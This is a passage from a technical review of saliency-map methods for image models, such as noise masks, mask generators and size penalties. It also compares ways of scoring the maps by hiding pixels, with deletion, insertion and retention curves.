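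The mask also depends partly on the random seed. Trędowicz and colleagues repeated the optimisation with five seeds, and the overlap between the resulting masks corresponds to a Dice coefficient of roughly 0.7 to 0.76, so about a quarter of a mask's area, or slightly more, changes from run to run. The overlap between masks for a vision transformer and a convolutional network was only about 0.2, so the choice of model mattered far more than the seed.

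Dabkowski and Gal trained a separate generator for each of three classifiers. The masks for AlexNet, the oldest and weakest of the three, were stronger and slightly larger. This may be because AlexNet needs more evidence, although differences between the generators could also contribute.

In NEM-U, Møller and colleagues build the explained model into the generator. The frozen model serves as the shrinking half of a U-Net, and training adjusts only the enlarging half, which has 9 to 10 million weights. The generator can reuse features the explained model has already computed, and it returns a mask in 0.002 seconds. RELAX, which hides random parts of each image many times and compares the embeddings, took 2.048 seconds.

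A drawback of this faster method is that the map also depends on the generator's training images. For SimCLR, a NEM-U generator trained on the VOC photographs kept 21% of the average VOC test image, while one trained on the COCO photographs kept 6% of the average COCO image. COCO tends to have smaller objects, which may explain some of the difference. Both the training and test images changed, so these results don't show how much each contributed.

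Møller and colleagues point out that training a generator saves time only if there are enough images to explain. If training takes five hours, the generator makes up for that time after 450 images when compared with a method that takes 40 seconds per image, and after about 3,700 when compared with one that takes 4.9 seconds. A hospital that wants a map for every scan would save time with a generator, but direct optimisation is the safer choice for one unusual scan after a suspected error. For future work, Møller and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the generator supplies a mask and a short optimisation adapts it to the image.

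### How much gets through the noise

Noise hides single pixels better than it hides areas. The average of $n$ independent noise values has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$ times that of a single one. Over a uniform patch of 15 by 15 pixels, noise of scale 1 therefore averages to about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{225}} \approx 0.07$$

If the patch has a brightness of 0.7 and its surroundings 0.4, the noise hides the difference between any two pixels, but the average over the patch is off by only about 0.07, so the difference of 0.3 is still obvious. Fine texture mostly disappears, because averaging removes it along with the noise. A filter that matched the texture across the whole patch could recover some of it, but a network is unlikely to have such a filter for an irregular pattern.

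U-Noise adds noise to the image without removing anything, so a region its map marks as unimportant may belong to a large organ whose brightness and rough outline the model still uses. Fong and Vedaldi's blend can instead use noise as the fill, fading each pixel out as the noise comes in, so that none of the original pixel remains at a mask value of $m = 0$. *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (Formby, Wang and Smith, 2026) does this in its method, SANM, using noise with the same mean and standard deviation as the image. The noisy areas then keep the image's overall brightness and contrast, so they disrupt the classifier less than a black patch would.

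*Restricting the Flow* (2020) goes further and puts a figure in bits on what gets through. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The method adds noise to a feature map inside the network instead of to the pixels, and fades the signal in the same way:

$$Z = m R + (1-m)\,\varepsilon$$

$R$ is the original value of a cell in the feature map, and $\varepsilon$ is normally distributed noise. The noise has the same mean and variance as $R$, so the later layers still receive values of the usual size.

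Take a cell whose values have been rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let its value for this image be $r$. The mixture $Z$ then follows a normal distribution with mean $mr$ and standard deviation $1-m$. If nothing got through, $Z$ would follow the standard normal distribution whatever the image. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution departs from another, compares the two:

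$$\text{bits} = \frac{1}{\ln 2}\left(\frac{(1-m)^2 + m^2 r^2 - 1}{2} - \ln(1-m)\right)$$

For $r = 1$ this gives 0 bits at $m = 0$, 0.02 at $m = 0.1$, 0.64 at $m = 0.5$ and 3.2 at $m = 0.9$, and it grows without limit as $m$ approaches 1. Unusual values give more bits. For example, a cell with $r = 3$ gives 2.1 bits at $m = 0.5$.

Averaged over images, this figure is an upper bound on the information that $Z$ carries about $R$. Computing the exact amount would require the unknown true distribution of $Z$ over all images. The method uses a normal distribution instead, which can only raise the average. Optimisation then adds noise to lower the total number of bits while keeping the classification score high, and a weight $\beta$ sets how much the bits count relative to the score. *Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers* (2020) applies the same procedure to transformers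 and scores each token by summing the information over its features.

*Restricting the Flow* acknowledges that a bound of zero means only that the classifier could do without that cell. The bound also applies to cells, not pixels. Neighbouring cells respond to overlapping parts of the image, so information about a pixel can still get through one cell when another is pure noise.

Measuring information in bits also shows why noise on a uniform patch hides less than it seems to. For normally distributed signal and noise, the information that gets through is $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2$ of one plus the ratio of signal variance to noise variance. If the patch's brightness varies from image to image with a standard deviation of 0.2, one pixel under noise of scale 1 transmits 0.03 bits. The average of the 225-pixel patch transmits 1.7 bits, enough to distinguish about three levels of brightness. Adding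 up the bits from each pixel would give 6.4, which is too high because the pixels all share the same underlying brightness.

Blur lets coarse brightness through by design. Fong and Vedaldi preferred it because noise and constant fills create sharp contrasts that an optimiser can exploit more easily. SEAMS tries to limit the model's reliance on blurred leftovers by mixing in a distractor, a distorted copy of the same image with random rotation, swirls, altered colours and missing rectangles. A fully hidden pixel becomes

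$$\alpha \times \text{distractor} + (1-\alpha) \times \text{blur}$$

where $\alpha$ is the mask's budget. This safeguard weakens as the mask shrinks. A run starts with $\alpha = 0.25$, but with the final budget of 1.7% that SEAMS averaged for class probabilities, a hidden pixel is 98.3% blur. The blur can then provide much of the evidence: for a photograph of a spaniel, the class probability was 0.93 with blur around the kept region but 0.34 with plain grey.

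Experiments have not settled whether it is better to fill hidden pixels with noise or to darken them during training. When Møller and colleagues compared the two on VOC, noise put more of the mask inside human-drawn object boxes for SwAV and SimCLR. For the network trained on labels, noise lowered that share from 82% to 50% and produced nearly uniform masks. They chose the loss weights by looking at masks, and if they did so only with darkened pixels, the comparison is biased towards darkening. Agreement with human boxes also measures plausibility more than faithfulness.

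### Keeping the mask small

Fong and Vedaldi, Møller and colleagues, and Suhail and colleagues all use an L1 penalty, which adds up the mask values, to rule out the trivial mask that keeps everything visible. Its flaw is that it measures total visibility rather than the number of visible pixels. In a 256 by 256 slice, the penalty is 32,768 whether half the pixels are shown in full or every pixel is shown at half strength. If the fill is black, the second mask only halves the picture's brightness, which has little effect on many models.

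Dimming is also the easiest way for an optimiser to lower the penalty. Reducing every pixel from full visibility to 90% barely affects the model but lowers the penalty by a tenth. The resulting mask has a low loss but doesn't show which parts of the image matter.

The size limits differ in how they treat dimming. The table compares two masks with the same total visibility by their average penalty per pixel before weighting. For the log penalty, the table sets the noise level $B$ to one minus the visibility, or to 0.01 where a pixel is clear.

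| Size limit | Every pixel 30% visible | 30% of pixels fully visible, the rest hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Log penalty | 0.36 | 1.38 |
| L1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| L1 of $m - m^2$ | 0.21 | 0 |
| Fixed area, by sorting | 0.21 | 0 |
| Normalise and clip (budget used) | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Match to Beta(0.2, 0.5) | no upper limit | no upper limit |

U-Noise's log penalty favours the dimmed mask because it pushes hardest on nearly clear pixels. Only the segmentation loss pushes towards sharp differences between pixels.

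Suhail and colleagues add a penalty on $m - m^2$, which is zero at 0 and 1 and largest at 0.5. Møller and colleagues instead compare the masked image with its inverse, which shows what the mask hides, and aim to penalise masks that give the two similar embeddings. A mask that leaves everything half visible makes the two images identical, so it should get the largest penalty. Their printed formula rewards similarity, but this is probably a sign error, since the accompanying text describes a penalty.

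Neither remedy settles how heavily to penalize a mask's size. When Suhail and colleagues relaxed the area penalty, their masks grew from a small distinctive region of a dog to a larger part with some background, and finally to the entire dog. A reader who saw only one of these masks might conclude that the classifier needs just a small region, or that it needs the whole animal. Fong and colleagues make the same objection to their own earlier method. Its loss adds a score, an area and a measure of smoothness, which have no common unit, so masks made with different weights are hard to compare.

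Fong and colleagues solve this by fixing the area in advance. Their method sorts the mask values from lowest to highest and compares them with a list of zeros followed by ones. With ten pixels and an area of 30%, the target list has seven zeros and three ones. A mask that shows every pixel at 30% has a squared difference from the target of $7 \times 0.3^2 + 3 \times 0.7^2 = 2.1$, while a mask with three fully visible pixels and seven hidden ones matches exactly. Sorting ignores position, so the optimiser can place the three pixels wherever they give the highest score. The penalty for differing from the target also has a weight, but they set it so high that its exact value makes little difference.

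They repeat this for areas of 5%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, with 1,600 steps each, and select the smallest area at which the masked image scores at least as high as the original. In theory, no smaller smooth mask would do as well, but gradient descent may miss the best mask, and the result can only be one of the six sizes. A reported area of 20% means the search failed at 10% and succeeded at 20%, so the smallest sufficient region could be 11%.

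In SEAMS, the optimiser determines the mask's size. The method assigns a positive number to each pixel, divides it by the average over the image, multiplies by the budget $\alpha$ and caps the result at 1. Suppose four pixels have the numbers 6, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, which average 2, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. The mask values are then 1.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125, with the first capped at 1. Raising one pixel's number raises the average, which lowers the other pixels' values before the cap and can make those pixels less visible.

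The loss adds $2\alpha$ to the squared change in the output. A fall in class probability from 1 to 0.9 adds 0.01 to the loss, the same as showing another 0.5% of the image. Trędowicz and colleagues found that most masks end up nearly black and white. The competition alone doesn't guarantee this, since every run starts with a uniform mask of 25% that meets the budget exactly. Uniform masks fail later because the budget shrinks, and if every pixel were only 2% visible, the model's input would be almost entirely fill.

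Formby and colleagues control the whole distribution of mask values in SANM. The method fits a Beta distribution to the average and variance of each mask and penalises its divergence from Beta(0.2, 0.5). Beta distributions cover the range from 0 to 1 and have two shape parameters. When both parameters are below 1, as in this target, most values lie near 0 or 1. A mask that dims the whole image evenly has no variance, so it gets a very large penalty.

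However, a mask must leave many pixels partly visible to match this target perfectly. Under Beta(0.2, 0.5), about 51% of the values lie below 0.1 and 10% above 0.9, which leaves 39% in between. The average is 0.29 and the variance is 0.12. A strictly black-and-white mask with the same average would have a variance of 0.20, and SANM would penalise it too.

A fixed share also doesn't account for how much of the image is empty. In ultrasound images, hiding the black background was enough to satisfy SANM's limit, and the masks often kept most of the actual scan. Any method that prescribes a share of the whole image could have this problem on CT slices with a large dark border. Measuring the share only within the patient's body would avoid it.

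### Training the explained model along with the mask

A frozen model may fail on masked images simply because they look unlike its training images. SANM avoids this by training a U-Net mask generator and a ResNet-18 classifier together, with the classifier learning from masked and unmasked versions of every image. The loss has five equally weighted terms: the classification error on each version, the Beta penalty, a smoothness penalty on the mask, and the difference between the two versions' embeddings.

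The classifier lost little accuracy on most of the datasets:

| Dataset | Ordinary ResNet-18 | SANM, unmasked images | SANM, masked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 70.22% | 69.76% | 68.02% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.47% | 73.81% | 67.04% |
| Lung CT | 71.95% | 71.20% | 71.22% |
| Brain MRI | 88.16% | 87.07% | 86.02% |
| Abdominal ultrasound | 95.80% | 95.80% | 95.24% |

Masking reduced accuracy most on CIFAR-100, perhaps because its images have only 32 by 32 pixels, so few can be spared. When Formby and colleagues pasted ImageNet objects onto unrelated backgrounds, accuracy was higher with masks (59.97%) than for the ordinary classifier (57.23%). On ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 photographs chosen to mislead classifiers, accuracy was 2.09% with masks and 1.98% for the ordinary classifier, a difference of about eight photographs.

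They also removed parts of the loss one at a time on CIFAR-100. Without the Beta penalty, which limits the mask's size, the masks turned almost uniformly white and hid very little. Accuracy on masked images rose to 74.92%, but the insertion score fell to 27.35, compared with 61.06 for the full method. This score measures how quickly the class probability rises as pixels are added in the mask's order of importance. Removing any one of the other terms left the score between 58.61 and 59.16. The size limit therefore contributes the most to making the mask an explanation, and high accuracy on masked images is little evidence of a good explanation when the mask hides almost nothing.

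Like Kariyappa and colleagues' generator, SANM has the drawback of explaining only the newly trained classifier. Even for that classifier, the map directly covers only predictions on masked images. Formby and colleagues recommend comparing these with predictions on the unmasked images, because a disagreement indicates that something outside the mask affected the answer. Agreement supports only the claim that the kept region is sufficient. The generator also takes the entire image as input, so the shape of its mask could reveal the class.

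Formby and colleagues argue that the mask guarantees which information reached the classifier, but half-visible pixels still carry information. At $m = 0.5$ the signal is as strong as the noise, and the jointly trained classifier could well have learned to recover the signal. Even at $m = 0.1$, a uniform patch of 15 by 15 pixels can transmit about one bit of information on its brightness, roughly enough to tell light from dark, if brightness varies as much between patches as it does within the image. The 68.02% accuracy on ImageNet was measured with soft masks of this kind, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would do with the unimportant pixels fully removed.

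The insertion test is stricter because it either shows a pixel fully or replaces it with noise. On 500 ImageNet images, the class probability levelled off once about half the pixels were visible. The masks' average visibility was also about half, so these results support hiding about half of an image rather than the 71% that the Beta target implies.

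## Scoring a map by how much of the image can be hidden

A map that scores every pixel also ranks the pixels, and the hiding test checks that ranking. The test needs only the model being explained, a set of test images and something to cover the hidden pixels. It doesn't need gradients or a person to judge whether the map looks right.

### The procedure

1. Rank the pixels of each test image by score. In U-Noise the ranking runs backwards, because the pixels with the highest $B$ matter least.
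2. Choose an order. Hiding the least important pixels first tests whether the model can do without them. Hiding the most important first tests whether the model needs them.
3. Choose a fill, such as black, blur or noise.
4. Hide the pixels in steps, say 5% of the image at a time.
5. Run the frozen model after every step and record its performance.
6. Average the results over the test set, separately for each hidden share.
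7. Plot the averages against the hidden share.
8. Summarise the curve in one number, such as the area under it.

Hiding the least important pixels first produces a retention curve. It starts at the model's performance on untouched images and ends at its performance on images that are entirely fill.

Step 4 should hide the same share of every image. A fixed cutoff such as $B > 0.5$ might hide 20% of one image and 60% of the next, so averaging results at that cutoff would combine different points on the curve. Kibria and Lafond (2026), in *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification*, instead used percentiles of the saliency values, from 0 to 100 in steps of five.

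For a segmentation model, step 5 can compare the output with the radiologist's outline or with the model's own output on the untouched slice. Training a mask involves the same choice. If the output is compared with the outline, the curve starts at the model's ordinary accuracy and can rise. Comparing it with the model's own output suits an explanation better, because the curve starts at 1 and every change counts as a loss. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) did this for object detectors, scoring how similar the detections on a partly hidden image were to the original detection.

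Slices without any pancreas need a separate rule, because Dice is 0/0 when both outlines are empty. Some software returns 1 in that case, so a model that finds nothing in a black image scores 1 on those slices, which makes the right-hand end of the curve too high.

Twenty steps are usually enough to measure the area. If the curve never rises, joining equally spaced points with straight lines gives an area that is off by at most half the step size times the total drop. For a Dice curve that falls from 0.80 to 0 in steps of 5%, the error is at most 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.02. Twenty steps on 500 slices take 10,000 passes, which is fewer than occlusion sensitivity needs to map a single slice at U-Noise's settings.

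### Region perturbation, deletion and insertion

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended an earlier test on binary pixels to colour images and called it region perturbation. They hid the most important regions first, replacing a patch of 9 by 9 pixels with random values at each step. They stopped after 100 patches, or 15.7% of the image, because they cared only about the top of the ranking. Their score is the area over the perturbation curve:

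$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\Big\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} \big(f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)})\big) \Big\rangle$$

Here $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ patches have been replaced, $L$ is the total number of patches replaced, and the angle brackets denote an average over images. If the class score of one image falls from 0.9 to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in three steps, the drops are 0, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7, and their average is 0.425. A higher value indicates a better map. Samek and colleagues repeated the process ten times to even out the effect of the random fill, using 5,040 images from each of three collections. This takes about five million passes through the model per collection for each kind of map.

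*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced two widely used tests, deletion and insertion. Deletion sets pixels to a constant, starting with the most important, and tracks the class probability. A good map makes the probability drop sharply early on, so a smaller area under the probability curve is better. Insertion starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores the sharp pixels in the same order, so a larger area is better.

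Insertion starts from a blurred image because restoring an oval patch on a plain background would create a sharp outline, which could lead the classifier to report a balloon. Deletion doesn't use blur because a good classifier can infer the missing detail in a small blurred patch from its surroundings.

The insertion curve is the retention curve read from right to left, provided both use the same fill, because restoring the top 30% of an image's pixels gives the same result as hiding the bottom 70%. The areas under the two full curves are therefore equal. The areas differ when a study stops early, because the first 15% of a retention curve uses images that are almost intact, while the first 15% of an insertion curve uses images that are almost all fill and unlike anything the model saw in training.

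Retention and insertion test whether the marked region is sufficient, while deletion uses different images and tests whether it is necessary. If a map marks only one seal in the photograph with two seals, the retention curve stays high because the marked seal is the last thing to disappear. The deletion curve also stays high at first because the second seal keeps the probability up, and this counts against the map. A mask trained to preserve the output should do better on retention and insertion than on deletion.

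The two orders can also favour different models. Kibria and Lafond compared classifiers pretrained on captions with classifiers pretrained on class labels. The caption-pretrained classifiers were more sensitive to losing salient regions, while the label-pretrained ones were slightly more robust to losing the other regions.

A map's score also depends on how spread out the map is. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that deletion gives better scores to sharp maps and insertion to spread-out ones, which bring in secondary evidence sooner. It prefers deletion for evaluation because deletion starts with images close to the original. A retention curve also starts with such images.

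### One name for opposite tests

"Deletion" can mean removing the most important pixels first or the least important first. Trędowicz and colleagues use the word for both in the same paper. Their SEAMS masks score 0.257 on a deletion test where lower is better, and 68.1 out of 100 on one where higher is better. The two scores are for explanations of different vision transformers. Both results are good, but a reader who confused the tests would take one of them for a bad result.

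*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) adds another version. Its printed formula removes the least important pixels first and plots how much the output changes, although the sentence before the formula describes the opposite order. With a single fill, the deletion area under this formula is exactly one minus the insertion area, so it adds no information. The published scores suggest that the code used the usual order. Each score is the insertion area minus the deletion area, and for all three methods compared on a ConvNeXt classifier, it was lower with blur than with black. Under the printed formula, blur should have raised it, because Petsiuk and colleagues found that blur raises insertion scores for every method.

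| Test | Hidden first | Curve shows | Good area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region perturbation, Samek and colleagues | Most important | Fall in class score | Large |
| Deletion, Petsiuk and colleagues | Most important | Class probability | Small |
| Deletion with a grey fill, Trędowicz and colleagues | Most important | Class probability | Small |
| Pixel deletion, Trędowicz and colleagues | Least important | Class probability | Large |
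| Printed deletion formula, Møller and colleagues | Least important | Change in output | Small |

*Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) avoids the confusion by including the removal order in each metric's name. Deletion-MoRF removes the most relevant pixels first, and Deletion-LeRF removes the least relevant first. Any paper that reports a deletion score should do the same, or at least state whether a high or low score is better.

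### Two curves that cross

Suppose two maps for the same segmentation model give these invented Dice values, with the least important pixels hidden first:

| Hidden share | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Map B | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0 |

Joining the points with straight lines gives these areas:

$$\text{Area}_A = 0.25\,(0.40 + 0.79 + 0.70 + 0.30 + 0) = 0.5475$$

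$$\text{Area}_B = 0.25\,(0.40 + 0.74 + 0.70 + 0.60 + 0) = 0.61$$

Map B wins on area. But someone who wants to hide a quarter of each slice and lose no more than 0.02 in Dice can only use map A, which loses 0.01 there while map B loses 0.06. Other summaries split the same way:

| Summary | Map A | Map B | Better map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the whole curve | 0.5475 | 0.61 | B |
| Average Dice up to 50% hidden | 0.77 | 0.745 | A |
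| Dice with 50% visible | 0.70 | 0.70 | Equal |
| Dice with 25% visible | 0.30 | 0.60 | B |
| Most that can be hidden for a loss of 0.02 | 28% | 8% | A |

A researcher who chose the summary after seeing the curves could make either map score better. Researchers therefore have to fix the summary, the order, the fill and the range of hidden shares beforehand. For the range, studies usually compute insertion and deletion over all the pixels, but some use only 3.6%, 30% or 50% of them, according to *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023).

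(Five points are also too few for a real comparison. By the rule for falling curves, each area could be off by 0.10, which is more than the difference between the maps.)

*Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) compares three methods by removing the most important pixels first. The curve for Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, had by far the steepest fall at the start but then levelled off. A score computed from only the start of the curve would therefore favour this method more than a score computed from the whole curve would.

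In a comparison by Trędowicz and colleagues on one vision transformer, the optimised masks of iGOS++ beat AttnLRP, which traces the output backwards through the network, by 59.3 to 54.8 on area. But AttnLRP won by 54.8 to 42.8 when only the top 10% of pixels were visible. The fill for hidden pixels also changed, from a constant to an estimate from neighbouring pixels, so the switch from area to a single cutoff may not explain all of the reversal.

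Performance with a fixed share of the image visible, as in that 10% test, is the easiest summary to interpret. SEAMS kept the average class probability at 74.2% on the same model, which directly measures how much evidence a tenth of the pixels carries. However, this summary ignores the rest of the ranking. The area uses the whole ranking, but it gives the range from 80% to 90% hidden, where most models have already failed, as much weight as the first 10%.

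Tolerance, the largest share of the image that can be hidden for a stated loss, best fits the claim that a noise mask shows which parts of the image the model can do without. The Minimal Deletion Set uses the opposite order, hiding the most important parts first, and is the smallest share whose removal changes the predicted class.

There may be no single ranking that is best at every budget. Suppose the ear in a dog photograph gives a probability of 0.6, more than any other single patch. The eye and nose together give 0.9, but the ear with either of them gives only 0.7. A ranking that starts with the ear is then best for one patch but not for two. Møller and colleagues prove that maximising the insertion area gives the best region of every size if these regions are nested, with each contained in the next larger one. They accept that this condition is unrealistic for many models. When the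 regions aren't nested, curves like those of maps A and B can each be the best possible at some budget.

### What U-Noise measured

*U-Noise* plots the Dice coefficient against the share of each slice set to zero. Dice hardly changed until about 10% of the image was hidden, then fell steadily. The paper concludes that the segmentation model needs context from a large number of pixels.

That is one possible reason for the early fall. The mask may also rank the pixels badly, so that needed pixels are among the first to be hidden, or the model may react badly to the zeros themselves. Hiding pixels in random order on the same slices would help separate these explanations, but the paper doesn't report such a test.

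The curve is even harder to interpret because U-Noise trained the mask with noise but scored it by setting pixels to zero. Zeroing removes an area's average brightness, which noise leaves almost intact, so a region ranked correctly for noise can be ranked wrongly for zeroing. Running the same test with noise as the fill would show how much of the curve's fall is due to the switch from noise to zeros.

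The paper also contradicts itself about the threshold. One passage says that pixels with a map value below the threshold were set to zero, and a later one says that pixels above it were. Hiding the pixels above the threshold gives a retention curve, while hiding those below it would remove the most important pixels first. The pictures support the retention curve, because their caption describes the visible pixels as those with $B$ at or below 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and the first to appear belong to the pancreas. The first passage may refer to importance, which is higher where $B$ is lower, but it doesn't say so.

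U-Noise compared generators at one fixed setting, with half the image visible. The finding that larger generators do worse without pretraining is based on this one point of the curve. The paper describes the differences in Dice there as small and gives no intervals, so readers can't tell whether a second training run would reproduce them.

### Can only U-Noise be scored this way?

Any saliency map that ranks pixels by importance can be scored by the model's performance on obscured images, including maps from Grad-CAM and occlusion sensitivity. U-Noise wrongly claims that it allows this quantitative evaluation and other methods don't. The paper compares its map with those from Grad-CAM and occlusion sensitivity by eye, although the same zeroing code would have worked on all of them.

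Other researchers had already run such tests. Samek and colleagues scored three kinds of map by hiding regions in 2015. Petsiuk and colleagues applied deletion and insertion to Grad-CAM and to a sliding occlusion window in 2018. The test most similar to U-Noise's is in *Maximizing Invariant Data Perturbation with Stochastic Optimization* (2018), which turned the lowest-scored pixels grey and counted how many of 200 images changed class. It compared several methods with 0 to 100% of the pixels hidden, producing a form of retention curve three years before U-Noise.

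The remaining part of the claim is that U-Noise trains its mask for nearly the quantity that the test measures. Its generator learns to add as much noise as it can without making the segmentation fail, and the test measures how much of the slice can be hidden before the segmentation fails. Unlike a Grad-CAM score, each value of $B$ also sets an amount of noise, so it has a meaning outside the ranking. Anyone can add that noise to a new slice and check whether the segmentation still works.

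This closeness gives U-Noise an advantage in any comparison. A noise mask is trained with feedback from partly hidden images at every step, while Grad-CAM never uses such feedback. A higher retention curve would show that the mask is better at finding what can be hidden, but not that it better explains how the model works on the untouched image.

The SEAMS results give an idea of the size of such an advantage. Insertion and deletion measure the class probability, and on a small vision transformer the masks that preserved this probability had the largest gap between the two scores, at 0.565. With everything else unchanged, the gap was 0.547 for masks that preserved the embedding and 0.505 for masks that preserved the numbers for each image patch. These differences are modest, and the scores vary widely from image to image.

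Møller and colleagues go further and train their generator, Ra-NEM, for the score itself, teaching it to rank pixels so that the insertion area is as large as possible. Each training step picks a random number of top-ranked pixels to keep and one of three fills, two of which are also used in the final test. Ra-NEM had the best score on three of four classifiers but came fifth on VGG16, 0.139 behind RISE. Møller and colleagues attribute this mainly to the generator having to predict a map for each new image, whereas most of the other methods query the model on the image itself.

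A fairer comparison would score every method with a fill that none of them trained on. It should also include the other order, since a mask trained for sufficiency wasn't trained to find what is necessary. Sarpong and Commey warn against relying on one measure, citing evidence that popular faithfulness measures agree only weakly and often put the same method at opposite ends of the ranking.

### What to compare a score with

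A retention curve depends on the model and the fill used for hidden pixels, as well as the map. If a classifier still works with 60% of the image hidden, the map may be good, or the classifier may work almost regardless of which pixels are hidden. Comparing the map with baselines distinguishes these cases.

The most common baseline is a random order, and saliency methods do not always beat it. Samek and colleagues found that gradient-based maps did worse than a random order on one of their three image collections. In one set of results in *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021), a random order scored better on insertion than occlusion did, with 0.233 against 0.154.

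Hiding random pixels isn't always a fair baseline, though. If half the pixels disappear at random, each 15 by 15 patch still has about 112 of its 225 pixels, enough to estimate its brightness and much of its shape, whereas a map usually hides whole patches. On the other hand, scattered black dots might disrupt a network's edge detectors more than one black patch does. The baseline should therefore hide random patches about as large as the areas the map hides. The map of a different test image also works, because its marked regions have a typical size and position but no connection to the image being tested.

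A centre-first map ranks pixels as more important the closer they are to the middle of the picture. Photographers tend to put their subject there, and the pancreas also appears in a limited part of a CT slice. A map that scores no better than this baseline may show little more than where objects usually are.

The most important baseline for U-Noise is an edge map, which scores pixels by how sharply the brightness changes. Besides the pancreas, U-Noise's maps highlight the outline of the body and the borders of nearby organs. An edge detector would mark those borders without using the segmentation model at all. If the edge map has a similar retention curve, we have learned little about the model from the noise mask.

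*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) recommends an upper reference as well, which is the best score a search over orders can find. There are too many orders to try them all, but a search can hide the patch that does the least harm at each step. With 289 patches, this takes 289 + 288 + … + 1 = 41,905 passes per image, or nearly ten minutes at the speed of U-Noise's occlusion runs. A few dozen slices would be enough to show how much room there is for improvement. If a random order had an area of 0.45 and the search found 0.70, map B from the example would be 64% of the way from the first to the second, and map A 39%.

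### How certain a score is

Scores vary for several reasons, and a published margin often covers only one of them. Petsiuk and colleagues report a deletion score of 0.1076 ± 0.0005 for RISE on one classifier. The margin comes from three runs with different random masks, so it doesn't measure how the score would change with other test images. For learned masks, the score can also change from one training run to another.

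The most useful interval is for the difference between two maps on the same images. Suppose two maps have average Dice values of 0.70 and 0.68 at 50% hidden in 100 patients, and each varies between patients with a standard deviation of 0.20. Most of this variation comes from some patients being harder to segment with either map. If the difference within each patient has a standard deviation of 0.05, the average difference of 0.02 has a standard error of 0.005 and a 95% interval from about 0.01 to 0.03. Treating the two sets of scores as separate samples would give a standard error of 0.028, large enough that the difference could easily be chance.

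Trędowicz and colleagues made paired comparisons of this kind and corrected them for the number of methods tested. For medical images, the unit of analysis should be the patient. Neighbouring slices from one abdomen look much alike, and counting ten of them as independent results makes the interval too narrow.

### Ties and empty background

Many maps give large areas the same score. Grad-CAM sets every negative value to zero, sparse masks leave most pixels near zero, and a noise mask gives every robust pixel roughly the maximum noise. These ties are all among the least important pixels, so they affect the retention curve much more than the deletion curve. If 60% of the pixels share the lowest score, the map doesn't rank them, and the retention curve up to 60% hidden depends on how the software breaks ties.

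Samek and colleagues define the hiding order by strict inequality, which doesn't settle the order of parts of the image with equal scores. Møller and colleagues say only that a fixed rule breaks such ties. A rule that goes row by row would hide tied parts at the top of the picture first. In photographs the top is often sky, and hiding it first makes the map look better than it is. Breaking ties at random and averaging over several draws is safer, as is hiding each tied group in one step and plotting only the points between groups.

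Coarse maps also have ties, since one Grad-CAM cell covers a block of 16 by 16 pixels. *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods* (2022) describes a procedure that masks each cell's whole block at once. Enlarging the map smoothly first would break the ties, but the new differences between pixels would come only from interpolation.

Empty background inflates the hidden share. If 30% of the pixels in a CT slice show the air around the patient, and the fill is as dark as the air, a map that ranks air lowest can hide 30% of the slice without changing the image. If it hides 40% of the slice, the extra 10% covers only 14% of the body. A random order with the same hidden share would cover 40% of the body, so the map can look better than a random order just by ranking the air lowest.

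The remedy, as with a limit on a mask's size, is to count only pixels inside the body, for every baseline as well as the map. This could matter for U-Noise's curve, because its slices include some air around the body. If much of the first 10% hidden was air, the segmentation model can tolerate losing even less of the body than the curve suggests.

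## What to put in place of hidden pixels

A network may fail on a half-erased picture because the evidence it needs is hidden, or because the picture is unlike its training images. Only the first cause is relevant to judging a saliency map, but the hiding test measures only the drop in performance, so it can't distinguish the two.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. A ResNet-50 classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% on the untouched photographs to 0.5% on the altered ones. New copies of the network, trained on photographs altered in the same way, reached 63.53%. The remaining 10% of the pixels therefore still held most of the evidence, and the original network failed mainly because it had not been trained on such pictures. This mismatch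 between training and test images is called distribution shift.

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out patches of 16 by 16 pixels in a photograph of a flatworm. ResNet-50 then classified it as a crossword puzzle, jigsaw puzzle or cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were missing. With half of each image hidden, its predictions across ImageNet were concentrated in a few classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. They call this missingness bias. The predictions changed quickly even when the least relevant patches were hidden first, and with a quarter of the image hidden, most had little to do with the picture.

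Because of this bias, the hiding test may not separate good maps from bad ones. Jain and colleagues tried it on LIME, a method that scores regions by switching them on and off and recording the effect. They hid the regions ranked highest by each of four maps: one for the ResNet-50 being tested, one for a second ResNet-50 with a different random seed, one for a different architecture, and a random one. Hiding them changed the tested network's answers at about the same rate for all four maps.

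### What each fill leaves behind

No colour is neutral for every model. If zero stands for air in a CT slice, a black patch in the abdomen looks like a pocket of gas, which is a possible finding rather than missing information. Jain and colleagues made LIME maps with eight fill colours and compared the top regions for each pair of colours. For ResNet-50, the maps agreed barely more than random maps.

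A more natural fill reduces the shock to the model but usually does so by resembling what it replaced.

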